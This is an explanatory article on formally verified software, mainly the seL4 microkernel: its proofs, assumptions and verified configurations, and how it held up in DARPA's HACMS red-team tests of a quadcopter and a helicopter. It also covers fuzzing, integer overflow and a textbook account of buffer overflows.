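# Formally verified software under red-team attack and fuzzing, and its lessons for AI safeguards

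## What a software proof establishes and how attackers look for bugs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program does what its designers intended. The designers first write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. People or AI systems then write a proof that the program meets this specification, and a computer checks each step. Most software has no such proof. Its makers test it, release it, and fix the faults that users and attackers find.

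Two of the best-known verified programs, seL4 and CompCert, have also come under sustained attack. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core with only the few functions that must run with full hardware privilege. It has a machine-checked proof that its C code implements its specification. CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into processor instructions, with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's behavior. Professional attackers who had the source code failed to break out of the part of a drone's software where seL4 confined them. About six years of processor time on random testing found errors only in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. Most safeguards fail under enough search, so what was different about the ones that held, and can engineers build safeguards for AI systems the same way?

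### A proof about one line of code

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Each step needs the midpoint of two positions, `l` and `r`. The obvious way to compute it in C is `(l + r) / 2`, where division rounds down. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Greenaway, Lim and colleagues, 2014) uses this line as an example of how hard a simple-looking proof about C can be.

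Suppose l and r are unsigned 32-bit numbers, so each ranges from 0 to 2^32 − 1 (about 4.3 billion). A reasonable specification is that whenever l < r, the result m satisfies l ≤ m < r. The function is functionally correct if it meets this specification on every input the proof covers.

A computer can prove the claim without help for ordinary whole numbers, but the claim is false for machine numbers, because a sum that passes 2^32 − 1 wraps round to zero and continues from there. For example, when l = 2,147,483,648 and r = 2,147,483,650, the function returns 1. Greenaway and colleagues could prove the property only by adding the precondition l + r < 2^32. Even then, three experienced verification engineers took a median of ten minutes to prove it.

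The alternative is to change the code to `l + (r - l) / 2`. Since l < r, the difference r − l is positive, so half of it, rounded down, is at least 0 and less than r − l. Adding l gives a number that is at least l and less than r, so it fits in 32 bits. This proof covers every pair with l < r. In the Viper Project's *Overflow Checking*, Gobra, an automated verifier for Go, rejects the first version for possible overflow and accepts the second.

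*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes how Jon Bentley, a textbook author, proved a binary search correct and tested it, yet the same error remained in the program for two decades. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, contained the error for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Bentley's reasoning was correct for ideal integers, but it relied on the unstated assumption that machine integers behave the same way. A computer that checks the proof against an accurate model of machine arithmetic will reject the proof unless that assumption is stated.

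### Refinement, trust and assumptions

For l = 10 and r = 20, the midpoint specification allows any answer from 10 to 19, and the code always returns 15. A program or model refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows all of its behaviours, so here the code refines the specification. Refinements can be chained, so if the processor instructions refine the C program, and the C program refines the specification, then the instructions refine the specification too. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that engineers can therefore reason about a verified kernel from its specification alone.

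But a function that always returned l would also satisfy the midpoint specification. A binary search built on it would still find its value and the proof would be valid, but the search would be uselessly slow because it would step through the list one element at a time. Heiser concedes that functional correctness does not make a specification a good one, and that nobody can prove a specification has every property people expect, because the expectations are informal. Engineers can still prove particular properties of the specification itself, as the seL4 team did for several security properties.

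Proofs about real programs are long. The first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser, and no person could check that reliably. Engineers therefore use proof assistants, software such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, in which people or AI systems write proofs that a computer checks. A small core called the proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. Everything around this core, including any AI model that suggests steps, can be complex and have bugs, because the checker should reject a bad step.

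The proof checker belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but has no correctness proof of its own. For the midpoint function, that would usually also include the compiler, the processor, and the software that translates C into mathematics for the proof. This translation is delicate because C leaves some operations undefined. If the sum of two signed numbers overflows, the language standard lets the compiler do anything, and Greenaway and colleagues note that one version of the widely used GCC compiler would simplify the test `s + 1 > s` to "true". Bloch's first published repair for C relied on a signed addition that could overflow, and he corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

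A proof assumption is a statement about hardware, unverified code or the environment that a proof relies on but does not establish. One example is that the processor adds correctly. Another, if unverified code calls the midpoint function, is that every caller passes an l smaller than r. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the kernel's assumptions and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about those before the proof checker. It adds that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the theorem no longer predicts what the kernel will do.

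Proving functional correctness also takes more effort than proving simpler properties. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) contrasts type systems, which scale to as much code as people can write but exclude only simple errors, with interactive proof assistants, which gave the strongest guarantees but at that time could handle only programs of roughly 100,000 lines. Tools like Facebook's Infer fall between the two. Infer can process millions of lines, but it shows only that a program is free of null-pointer exceptions and resource leaks. Calling software "verified" therefore means little without specifying which property was proved.

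### Why testing cannot replace proof

A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible input pairs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made this argument about a circuit at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications would have taken that machine more than 10,000 years. Modern hardware, at a billion multiplications a second, could finish in about seven months. But adding one bit to each input quadruples the work, so going from 27 bits to 32 multiplies it by about a thousand, and a compiler or an operating system takes far longer inputs than that.

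Testers therefore sample inputs, and how well this works depends on which inputs cause failures. The midpoint error affects about half of all input pairs, so a test that drew l and r at random from the full range would find it almost at once. But programmers ran the line inside binary search, where l and r are positions in an array. There it fails only on arrays of about a billion elements or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s. Random testing would need about 2^64 attempts, on average, to find an error that affected a single pair.

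Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left, and that showing this requires looking inside the program and using its structure. The short proof about `l + (r - l) / 2` relies on how the expression is built, without choosing values for l or r. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra saw no reason why the number of test cases for software could not eventually fall to zero.

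Bloch drew nearly the opposite lesson from the midpoint error: one has to test a program even after proving it correct. In practice, developers do both. The seL4 developers run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. Some test the hardware interfaces whose behavior the proof assumes, and some test versions of the kernel that have no proof. Others run verified code to check whether the specification describes what the developers meant. Little of this testing duplicates the proof, which already shows that the verified code matches its specification.

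### From bug to exploit

Fisher and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw in a computer system, and an exploit as an attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain unauthorised access. Many bugs never lead to an exploit, but a buffer overflow is the classic example of one that does.

MITRE's *CWE-121*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a short C program that reserves 256 bytes of memory for text and then copies in whatever the user supplies. The copying function, `strcpy`, copies to the end of the text without checking whether it fits. Anything beyond 256 bytes spills into neighbouring parts of the stack, the region of memory that also holds the return address, which is the location of the instruction the processor should run when the current function finishes.

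If the spill is random, the return address becomes nonsense and the program usually crashes. An attacker who knows the memory layout can instead place instructions in memory and make the text exactly long enough to replace the return address with the address of those instructions. When the function finishes, the processor jumps there and runs the attacker's code with the program's privileges. Common defences shuffle the memory layout or place a marker value on the stack and check whether it has changed. MITRE describes both as incomplete. A second bug that leaks addresses can undo the shuffling, and the marker doesn't stop an attacker from shutting the program down.

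Fisher and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage used a song file to attack a car. The file played normally on a PC, but extra data in it overflowed a buffer in the car's CD player and let them run their own code there. Because the car's internal networks were all connected, they could then replace the software on its other computers, which in a modern car control functions such as braking and acceleration.

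Programmers have understood this kind of bug for decades and still write it. In February 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI called buffer overflows "unforgivable defects" in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* and noted that they regularly lead to system compromise. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks writing outside the intended memory fifth and lists three specific kinds of buffer overflow further down. These bugs persist partly because software is so large. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies thousands of bugs in a mainstream operating system of tens of millions of lines, even on generous assumptions.

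A proof of functional correctness stops a buffer overflow attack at its first step by ruling out the overflow. A C program that writes past the end of a buffer has undefined behaviour and so cannot refine a specification, which means the verifier must show that every memory access stays in bounds. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* therefore lists buffer overflows among the errors that the kernel's verified versions do not contain, provided the proof assumptions hold. An attacker must then rely on a false assumption, a gap in the specification, or unverified software on the same machine.

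### Two ways of searching

Adversarial search is any process, human or automated, that looks for inputs or actions that defeat a safeguard. For verified software, the most important automated kind is fuzzing, which runs a program on very many generated inputs to provoke failures. The name dates from 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han et al., 2018) describes modern fuzzing as a loop. The fuzzer generates inputs, runs the target on them, and uses a bug oracle, a program that determines whether each run broke a stated rule. Many fuzzers then use the results to choose the next inputs.

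Fuzzers differ in how much information they use about the target program. A black-box fuzzer observes only inputs and outputs. A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic to find inputs that would reach unexplored paths, which takes a lot of computation per input. Grey-box fuzzers such as AFL collect less detailed information, typically a record of which parts of the code ran, so they can try many more inputs. Attackers and defenders use the same tools; Manès and colleagues name Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft among the companies that fuzz their own products.

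A fuzzer can find only the bugs its oracle can detect. Early fuzzers checked only for crashes, so they would miss the error in the unsigned midpoint function, which returns 1 without crashing. To catch it, the oracle would have to check that l ≤ m < r, which means someone would still have to write the specification. Compilers pose the same problem on a larger scale. Their worst failure is the wrong-code bug, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that behaves incorrectly. Csmith, the fuzzer that researchers used to test CompCert, had to generate whole C programs as inputs and needed a way to tell when a compiler had translated one incorrectly.

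A red team is a group of professional attackers whom an organisation hires to test a system's defences by trying to break it. Fisher and colleagues describe the red team's work in HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran to build vehicles that resist hacking. The team had six weeks with each version, along with the design documents and all the source code. It was not allowed physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Because the team had the documents and code, the test was harsher than most real attackers could mount, and secrecy could not explain why a system survived it.

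A red team tries far fewer things than a fuzzer, but its members can read the design, guess which assumption is weakest, and combine several small flaws into one attack. They run out of time and ideas, whereas a fuzzer can run for years without producing the kind of input that exposes a bug. Dijkstra's point applies to both, because a search that finds nothing has still tried only some of the possibilities. Such a result is stronger evidence when the target has a proof, because the proof already covers the verified code and the attackers can concentrate on the assumptions and the specification, which it does not cover.

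## How the seL4 microkernel isolates programs and what has been proved

An operating-system kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware does not confine it, so any bug in it could do arbitrary damage to the rest of the system. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives this as the reason for verifying the kernel first. The kernel also had to be small enough to verify. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a kernel with ten times as much to specify would take roughly a hundred times the work. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, about a thousandth the size of a conventional kernel.

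The designers kept seL4 small by leaving out everything that can run outside the kernel. File systems, network software and even device drivers run as ordinary programs. The kernel itself provides only a few mechanisms:

- A thread is a sequence of instructions that the kernel schedules on the processor.
- An address space is a set of tables that the processor uses to translate a program's addresses into locations in physical memory. If the tables have no entry for a location, the program cannot read or write it.
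- An endpoint is an object through which threads exchange messages. It stores nothing itself, so a message passes only when both the sender and the receiver are ready. Simpler notification objects carry signals.
- A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder specific rights over a specific object, such as a thread, an endpoint or a piece of memory.

The kernel keeps capabilities in memory that programs cannot write to, and a program refers to a capability only by its position in the program's own table. Five of the six system calls require a capability, and the sixth just gives up the processor. Mainstream systems instead check the requester's identity against a list of permissions. Heiser points out that this allows "confused deputy" attacks, in which an attacker tricks a privileged service into misusing its own rights.

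### Two programs and one channel

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes two programs, A and B, that share one endpoint. A holds a capability with the Send right to the endpoint, and B holds one with the Receive right. Each also holds capabilities to its own memory. To send a message, A makes a system call that gives the position of its endpoint capability. The kernel looks up that position in A's capability table, checks for the Send right, waits until B is ready to receive, and delivers the message.

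Suppose an attacker takes complete control of A and can run any instructions there. The attacker cannot write to B's memory, because A's address space has no entry for it and adding one would require a capability to that memory. Stopping B would require a capability to B's thread. Guessing numbers doesn't help, since every number refers to a position in A's own table. A has only the Send right to the endpoint, so it cannot receive messages meant for B, or pass capabilities through the endpoint, which requires a separate right called Grant.

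The attacker might instead try to make the kernel run out of memory. In seL4 this fails because the kernel never allocates memory for itself after it starts. At startup it gives capabilities for all free memory to an initial program, which divides the memory among the others. To create a thread or a page table, a program has to convert some of its own free memory into that object. Program A can therefore use up its own share, but not B's or the kernel's.

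A can still send B any message. According to Klein and colleagues, A can change at most itself, B's thread state and B's message buffer. If B's code mishandles a malformed message, the attacker may be able to take over B and use B's capabilities. The kernel limits how A can reach B, but B's programmers still have to make B safe against hostile messages.

### From the specification to the processor's instructions

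The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one before.

The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does but not how it does it. The team wrote it by hand in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A specification can also leave choices open, for instance by allowing the scheduler to run any ready thread.

The executable model settles those choices and adds the algorithms and data structures that manage the hardware. The team first wrote it as a prototype in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate the prototype into Isabelle/HOL automatically. By connecting the prototype to a hardware simulator and running real programs on it, the operating-system engineers could try out the design before anyone had proved it. The refinement proof between the model and the specification shows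 that the design does only what the specification allows.

The team then rewrote the kernel by hand in C. Klein and colleagues explain in the 2014 paper that Haskell programs need a body of supporting code much bigger than seL4 itself, which would have been hard to verify. That code also reclaims memory automatically, which makes it unsuitable for real-time systems. Writing the C by hand let the team optimise for speed, but they could introduce an error at any line. The refinement proof from the C code to the executable model rules those errors out. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the team finished this proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's marker for a step assumed without proof.

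At that point, the guarantee still depended on the C compiler. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof. So the team built a tool that proves that the compiled kernel's instructions behave as the C proof assumes. This checks one output of the compiler, whereas CompCert's developers proved the compiler itself correct. The tool relies partly on automatic solvers that seL4's developers consider less trustworthy than Isabelle/HOL, so this step of the proof is somewhat weaker than the others.

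If beh(X) is the set of behaviours that a description X allows, the whole chain is:

beh(instructions) ⊆ beh(C code) ⊆ beh(executable model) ⊆ beh(specification)

Any property that holds for every behaviour of the specification therefore holds for the instructions too.

### Integrity and confidentiality

As Murray and Sewell point out in *Above and beyond*, functional correctness alone does not rule out an insecure specification, so the team also proved security properties of the specification.

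*seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, begins with an access-control policy, which records what each program may do, and to what. In the example, the policy P contains (A, Send, endpoint) and (B, Receive, endpoint), and gives each program full authority over itself. A real system can have hundreds of thousands of capabilities, so a policy groups them under a few labels and sets an upper limit on what each group can do.

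They then proved two properties. Let auth(s) be all the authority that exists in the system when it is in state s, and suppose the system moves from s to s′ while A is running. Authority confinement means that A cannot gain rights beyond the policy, or give them to anyone else:

if auth(s) ⊆ P, then auth(s′) ⊆ P

Integrity means that A cannot change anything the policy does not allow it to change. In simplified notation, if W(A) is everything that P lets A change, then for every item of data x:

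if s(x) ≠ s′(x), then x is in W(A)

Authority confinement keeps the system within the same policy after each step, so the integrity limit applies for as long as the system runs. The theorem makes no assumption about A's code, so the limit would be the same even if A were a copy of Linux with millions of lines of code and many bugs.

It does restrict the policy, though. A must not have complete control over another program, since it could then act through that program. A and a program outside its label also must not share an endpoint with the Grant right. A program that can put a capability into another program's table may later be able to remove capabilities from that table, so Sewell and colleagues treat such an endpoint as giving each program complete control over the other.

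One example of how the theorem applies is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different classification levels and must never let information pass between them. A large, untrusted Linux system routes the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small manager program destroys the router, starts a fresh one, and gives it access only to the chosen network. Engineers don't have to verify Linux, because no router ever has access to both networks. The manager does, so its policy doesn't meet the theorem's conditions and engineers have to verify its behaviour separately.

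Confidentiality restricts what a program can read, just as integrity restricts what it can write. A partition is a part of the system that the kernel isolates except through declared channels. The team proved a strong form of confidentiality called non-interference, which means that a partition learns nothing about another unless the policy permits it. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* explains that the rules for which partitions may learn about which others come directly from the access-control policy.

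To state it in symbols, write s ≈ᵤ t if partition u cannot tell state s from state t. Suppose the same partition d runs next in both cases and the states become s′ and t′. In simplified form, the theorem is:

if s ≈ᵤ t, and also s ≈_d t whenever d may send information to u, then s′ ≈ᵤ t′

If d may not send anything to u, then u observes the same thing whether d runs from s or from t, even if s and t differ in all of d's secrets. If d may send to u, then d can pass on anything it can observe, but nothing else. The property's full name is *intransitive* non-interference, because permission to send from A to B and from B to C does not imply permission to send from A to C. For example, a policy can let A send to an encryption program and that program send to the network, without letting A send to the network directly.

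Confidentiality is harder than integrity to carry from the specification to the code. If the specification lets the scheduler run any ready thread, a kernel that chooses the thread according to a secret bit in A's memory still refines it, and B might learn the bit by noticing when it is scheduled. Non-interference therefore has to be stated in a form that refinement preserves, and the theorem that Klein and colleagues report holds for the C code.

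The confidentiality theorem also applies to fewer systems. It holds only between scheduling domains, which are groups of threads, each group with a predetermined amount of processor time. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where the team worked, listed further restrictions on the original proof: devices could not access memory directly, the kernel delivered no interrupts from devices, and the channels between partitions could not change while the system ran. Until 2026, developers also had to compile one schedule into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, has implemented and verified a way to load different schedules, so a system can use long time slices while it starts up and shorter ones afterwards.

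All these theorems apply only if the system starts in a state that matches its policy. Setting up that state by hand is easy to get wrong, since even the control software for a small drone involves tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. For some configurations, the team has also verified the program that does this setup when the machine starts, working from the developers' description of which program should hold which capabilities.

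### What the proof cost

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and a proof of about 480,000 lines, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. The seL4 team estimates that designing and building the kernel took two person-years, the proof another 11, and improving the proof tools nine more. Heiser says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

The kernel's small size reduced the total verification effort, but it also made each line harder to verify. Engineers can usually split a large program into modules and verify them one at a time. Under Heiser's quadratic rule, splitting a specification into ten equal modules would ideally cut the work to a tenth. Splitting a minimal kernel saves little work because its functions depend heavily on one another. Fisher and colleagues suggest this as one reason that seL4 took so much more effort than the CompCert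 compiler, which works in a series of mostly independent steps. They also suggest that a compiler's specification is short because the output only has to behave as the source code does, while a microkernel's correct behavior can't be described briefly.

The later security proofs took much less effort than the proof of functional correctness, because the team could prove the security properties for the abstract specification and use refinement to extend them to the C code.

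The verified kernel is nearly as fast as an unverified one. A microkernel's speed depends mostly on message passing, because programs must send messages to get services that a conventional kernel would provide itself. The seL4 team wrote a fast path for common messages and proved it correct. Fisher and colleagues report that a one-way message takes 227 processor cycles in seL4, about 10 percent more than the 206 in an unverified microkernel. They attribute such gaps to the labour of proving each extra optimisation, so developers tend to stop optimising once the kernel is fast enough.

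Heiser argues that 22 person-years for 10,000 lines is no more effort than traditional high-assurance software takes, and that software comes without a proof. Heiser also argues that only a highly reusable program can justify this effort. A kernel is among the most reusable kinds of software, because every system built on it gets the same isolation without a new kernel proof.

### What the proofs take for granted

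The seL4 project publishes its proof assumptions:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with.
- The kernel's assembly code is correct. This is about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores recent address translations, and doing so does not alter the kernel's own behaviour.
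- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and put it into a correct initial state.
- The kernel's own memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The team proved that the kernel meets the conditions for this, but people drew up the list of conditions, and the proof checker cannot tell whether they left one out.
- No device other than the processor and its memory-management unit accesses memory directly, or if one does, it does not misbehave.
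- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The proofs also assume that the kernel switches contexts correctly, saving one thread's registers and loading another's. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists this assumption alongside cache maintenance, and the release fixed flaws in both areas that had affected verified configurations.

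Engineers could remove some of these assumptions with more work. Other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification. The hard part is combining such results in a single proof.

The assumption about devices is easy to violate. Many network cards and disk controllers write directly to memory, bypassing the tables that confine ordinary programs. A faulty or malicious driver could make a network card write incoming data over the kernel. The seL4 developers state that the proof holds for a system with such devices only if someone verifies the devices' drivers. Some processors have a unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations takes it into account.

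The team knows that the last assumption, about information leaks, is false. The hardware model leaves out time, so the theorem does not cover timing channels. For example, B can time its own memory accesses, and slow ones may reveal that A has pushed B's data out of a shared cache. The kernel could prevent this by clearing all the hardware state the two programs share whenever it switches between them, but only if the processor allows it. Sison (2026) cites tests in which the x86 and Arm processors examined had no way to clear much of this state, so some timing channels could not be closed. In September 2026 Sison's group was still working to prove that seL4 can enforce this kind of protection, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026).

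### Which versions have which proofs

Each proof applies to a particular kernel configuration, which consists of a processor type and a set of enabled features. The table shows the main verified configurations in late 2026.

| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Instructions match C code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
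| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | April 2024 | April 2025 | August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | June 2020 | July 2021 | December 2021 | May 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | June 2026 | No | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No | No |

The dates for the standard RISC-V version come from *The seL4 Report* (Heiser, 2022). The foundation's list does not mention the RISC-V proof about instructions, so one 32-bit Arm configuration is the only one for which it lists every proof. It lists only the functional correctness proof for another 32-bit Arm configuration, which is for a different board and has floating-point arithmetic enabled.

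Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm on 21 August 2026, making 64-bit Arm the only listed configuration that has both security proofs and can host virtual machines. Engineers often use a virtual machine to run existing software on seL4, as they did with Linux on the drone that the HACMS red team attacked. Virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic made the security proofs harder because their data can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches to another program. The proof engineers had to develop new techniques to show that nothing leaks this way.

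The RISC-V proof of 29 June 2026 covers the mixed-criticality version of seL4, designed for machines where critical and less critical software share a processor. This version can give each program a strict time budget, for instance 2 microseconds in every 10, so that a busy network driver cannot delay a control loop past its deadline. The proof work also uncovered some of the faults the developers fixed in the July release. Proofcraft is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm.

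None of these proofs covers a kernel running on several processor cores at once. The developers plan to address this by running a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proofs for that arrangement to be finished in the third quarter of 2028.

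## The red-team tests of the HACMS quadcopter and helicopter

DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from August 2012 to April 2017 to find out whether engineers using formal methods could make real vehicles much harder to hack. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it.

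An Air Team and a Ground Team each worked on two vehicles, one that every researcher could study and one with restricted access. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the Air Team had $18 million and included Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the developers of seL4. The team's open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter, which it rebuilt and renamed the SMACCMcopter. Its restricted vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. The researchers tried each technique on the quadcopter before Boeing's engineers applied it to the helicopter.

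The Red Team came from Draper, a non-profit engineering laboratory; Assured Information Security (AIS), a penetration-testing company; and Oxford University. Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017) is the team's final report. AIS did most of the penetration testing. Its testers read the documents, watched the system run, and modelled how the designers might have built it under time limits, to guess where they had made concessions. The testers then started at those points to take the software apart, and used what they learned to choose the next attack. Meanwhile, Draper and Oxford wrote tools that extract mathematical models from code and search them for flaws.

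Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the Red Team took part in design meetings and told the builders after each phase which vulnerabilities it had found. The final vehicles were therefore the product of several rounds of repair as well as formal methods.

### What counted as an attack

The attackers had all the source code and design documents but no physical access to the vehicles. Fisher and colleagues explain that remote attacks were the priority because one attacker can hit many vehicles at once over a wide area, while physical attacks on that scale take far more resources.

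Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018), made two further assumptions. The first was that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one to crash the aircraft. The designers thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a military operator may do. An attacker who takes over an operator's identity can therefore fly the aircraft, and the designers saw no straightforward way to prevent that.

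The second assumption was that nobody can stop an attacker from jamming the radio link or flooding the receiver with messages, so the designers couldn't promise that a command would arrive. They could still require the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands, to carry out authorised ones promptly when no such attack was under way, and to switch to a planned behaviour when the link failed.

Draper adds that the programme decided early on to leave many other aspects of communications security out of scope.

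### The vehicles before the rebuild

By February 2013, the Red Team had taken control of all the programme's research vehicles, which still ran their original software. The quadcopter used unencrypted communications. The attackers connected to it in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer, and flew it themselves. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer had cared more about ensuring someone could always control the quadcopter than about keeping strangers out.

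The red team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory problems involving third-party components, according to Cofer and colleagues. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website. The attackers easily moved from the first computer they entered to the one that controls flight. Klein and colleagues write that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

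Standard authentication would have blocked the attack on the quadcopter. The helicopter's weakness was that its mission software was a single large application running on Linux, so an attacker who got into one part could reach the rest.

### Phase 1: a quadcopter without seL4

HACMS had three 18-month phases. In the first, the Air Team gave the quadcopter a slightly more powerful processor and rewrote most of its software.

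Galois created a programming language called Ivory for this work. Ivory generates C code but leaves out the features of C that most often lead to memory errors. Arrays have fixed lengths, pointers can't be null, and programs can't do arithmetic on pointers or request new memory while they run. The language's type system rejects unsafe programs automatically, so the programmer doesn't have to prove anything. Ivory does not establish functional correctness, so a program written in it can still do the wrong thing.

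A companion language, Tower, describes the tasks that run on the aircraft and the connections between them. From this description, Tower produces a model of the whole system in AADL, a standard language for describing hardware and software architectures. The Air Team used the model in three ways:

- AGREE, a verification tool, works with contracts that state what each component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. It tries to prove that if every component meets its contract, the whole system meets its own. If it fails, it produces a counterexample.
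- Resolute, a second tool, assembles arguments for claims that are harder to formalise. To support the claim that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station, engineers need evidence that the encryption works and that every command passes through decryption first. Resolute checks the second point by tracing how messages move through the model.
- Trusted Build generates the code that connects the components, along with the configuration of the operating system. Engineers therefore don't have to copy the design into code by hand.

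The rebuilt quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code, and DARPA puts the total at 100,000 lines. It could do almost everything the original could, though only about 80 percent of the GPS navigation was ready. The team proved that the software was memory-safe and would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft.

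The Red Team then had six weeks to disrupt the quadcopter by radio, and failed. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

But instead of seL4, this version ran eChronos, a small real-time operating system that the same research group had written for microcontrollers without memory protection. A kernel on such a chip can't confine a faulty task, so a single memory error anywhere could have exposed the whole aircraft. The result is good evidence for memory-safe code and authenticated commands, but it is not evidence for or against isolation by a verified kernel.

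seL4 was running on the helicopter's hardware by March 2014. Boeing's engineers placed it underneath the existing mission software, which consisted of 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux, and left that software as it was. Klein and colleagues point out that running a system in a virtual machine does not make it any more secure. The purpose of this step was to prepare for the next ones.

### Retrofitting by isolation

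Few engineers get to replace all the software in an existing aircraft. The HACMS developers compare their alternative to strengthening an old building against earthquakes by rebuilding its foundations and reattaching the original parts. Klein and colleagues describe it in four steps, using a simplified version of the helicopter's mission computer:

1. Run the existing system in one virtual machine on seL4.
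2. Split it into several virtual machines, with only the communication channels they need. In the example, one machine handles the ground station and another the camera-based navigation, while a separate component gives both access to the network.
3. Rewrite the most critical parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux. The engineers rewrote the communications, the cryptography and the mission manager in Ivory, and left the camera and Wi-Fi software on Linux.
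4. Work out what the whole system guarantees, given the isolation between components and the quality of each one.

The quadcopter's mission computer shows why this can work without anyone verifying Linux. The designers wanted to keep the encryption keys secret and let only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. They put the keys in a cryptography component and connected only that component to the flight computer's network driver. Linux could send the component messages but not read its memory. If the kernel enforces these boundaries and the cryptography component behaves correctly, an attacker who controls Linux can neither read the keys nor send commands to the flight computer.

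The argument requires trust in only a kernel and one small component, instead of millions of lines of code. Fisher and colleagues draw the general lesson that engineers should find the parts on which security depends, verify those, and confine the rest.

Other components could then be of ordinary quality. The helicopter's network component was written in standard C and included existing library code. An attacker who took it over could alter or inject network packets, but the cryptography component would reject them for lacking valid authentication.

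The method only works for properties that the boundaries between components can enforce. Isolation can keep the camera software from sending commands, for example, but the mission manager could still choose a bad route. Klein and colleagues expect the method to help less when the architecture changes while the system runs, or when a property depends on many or very large trusted components. They also assumed that the cryptography was correct.

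### Phase 2: attackers with full control of one partition

In the second phase, the team gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer to make it resemble the helicopter. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable and still ran eChronos. The mission computer communicated with the ground station and ran seL4 with two partitions. One partition held the security-critical code. The other held a Linux virtual machine with a camera program that tracked objects of a chosen colour, and had access to the camera and Wi-Fi drivers. The team included Linux as an example of the unverified software that real systems contain.

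Boeing set up the helicopter in a similar way. Its engineers rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added a component to check how much authority each ground station had. The helicopter's protocol can allow one station to operate the camera and another to change the route as well. The team used AGREE to verify a model of these rules.

The Red Team first tried to break in remotely and could not. To simulate a successful attack on Linux, the programme then gave the team root access to the Linux partition, which let it run any code there with administrator privileges.

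From this position they could destroy the camera program, but to do anything worse they had to escape their partition. They might do so through a kernel bug or a configuration that gave Linux a capability it should not have. A hardware device under their control might be able to write to another partition's memory, or the cryptography component might mishandle a message they sent it. They had the source code, so they could look for any of these.

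Fisher and colleagues report that the Red Team could not leave its partition "or disrupt the operation of the vehicles in any way". The team also attacked from inside the quadcopter's Linux partition during flight. The attack destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

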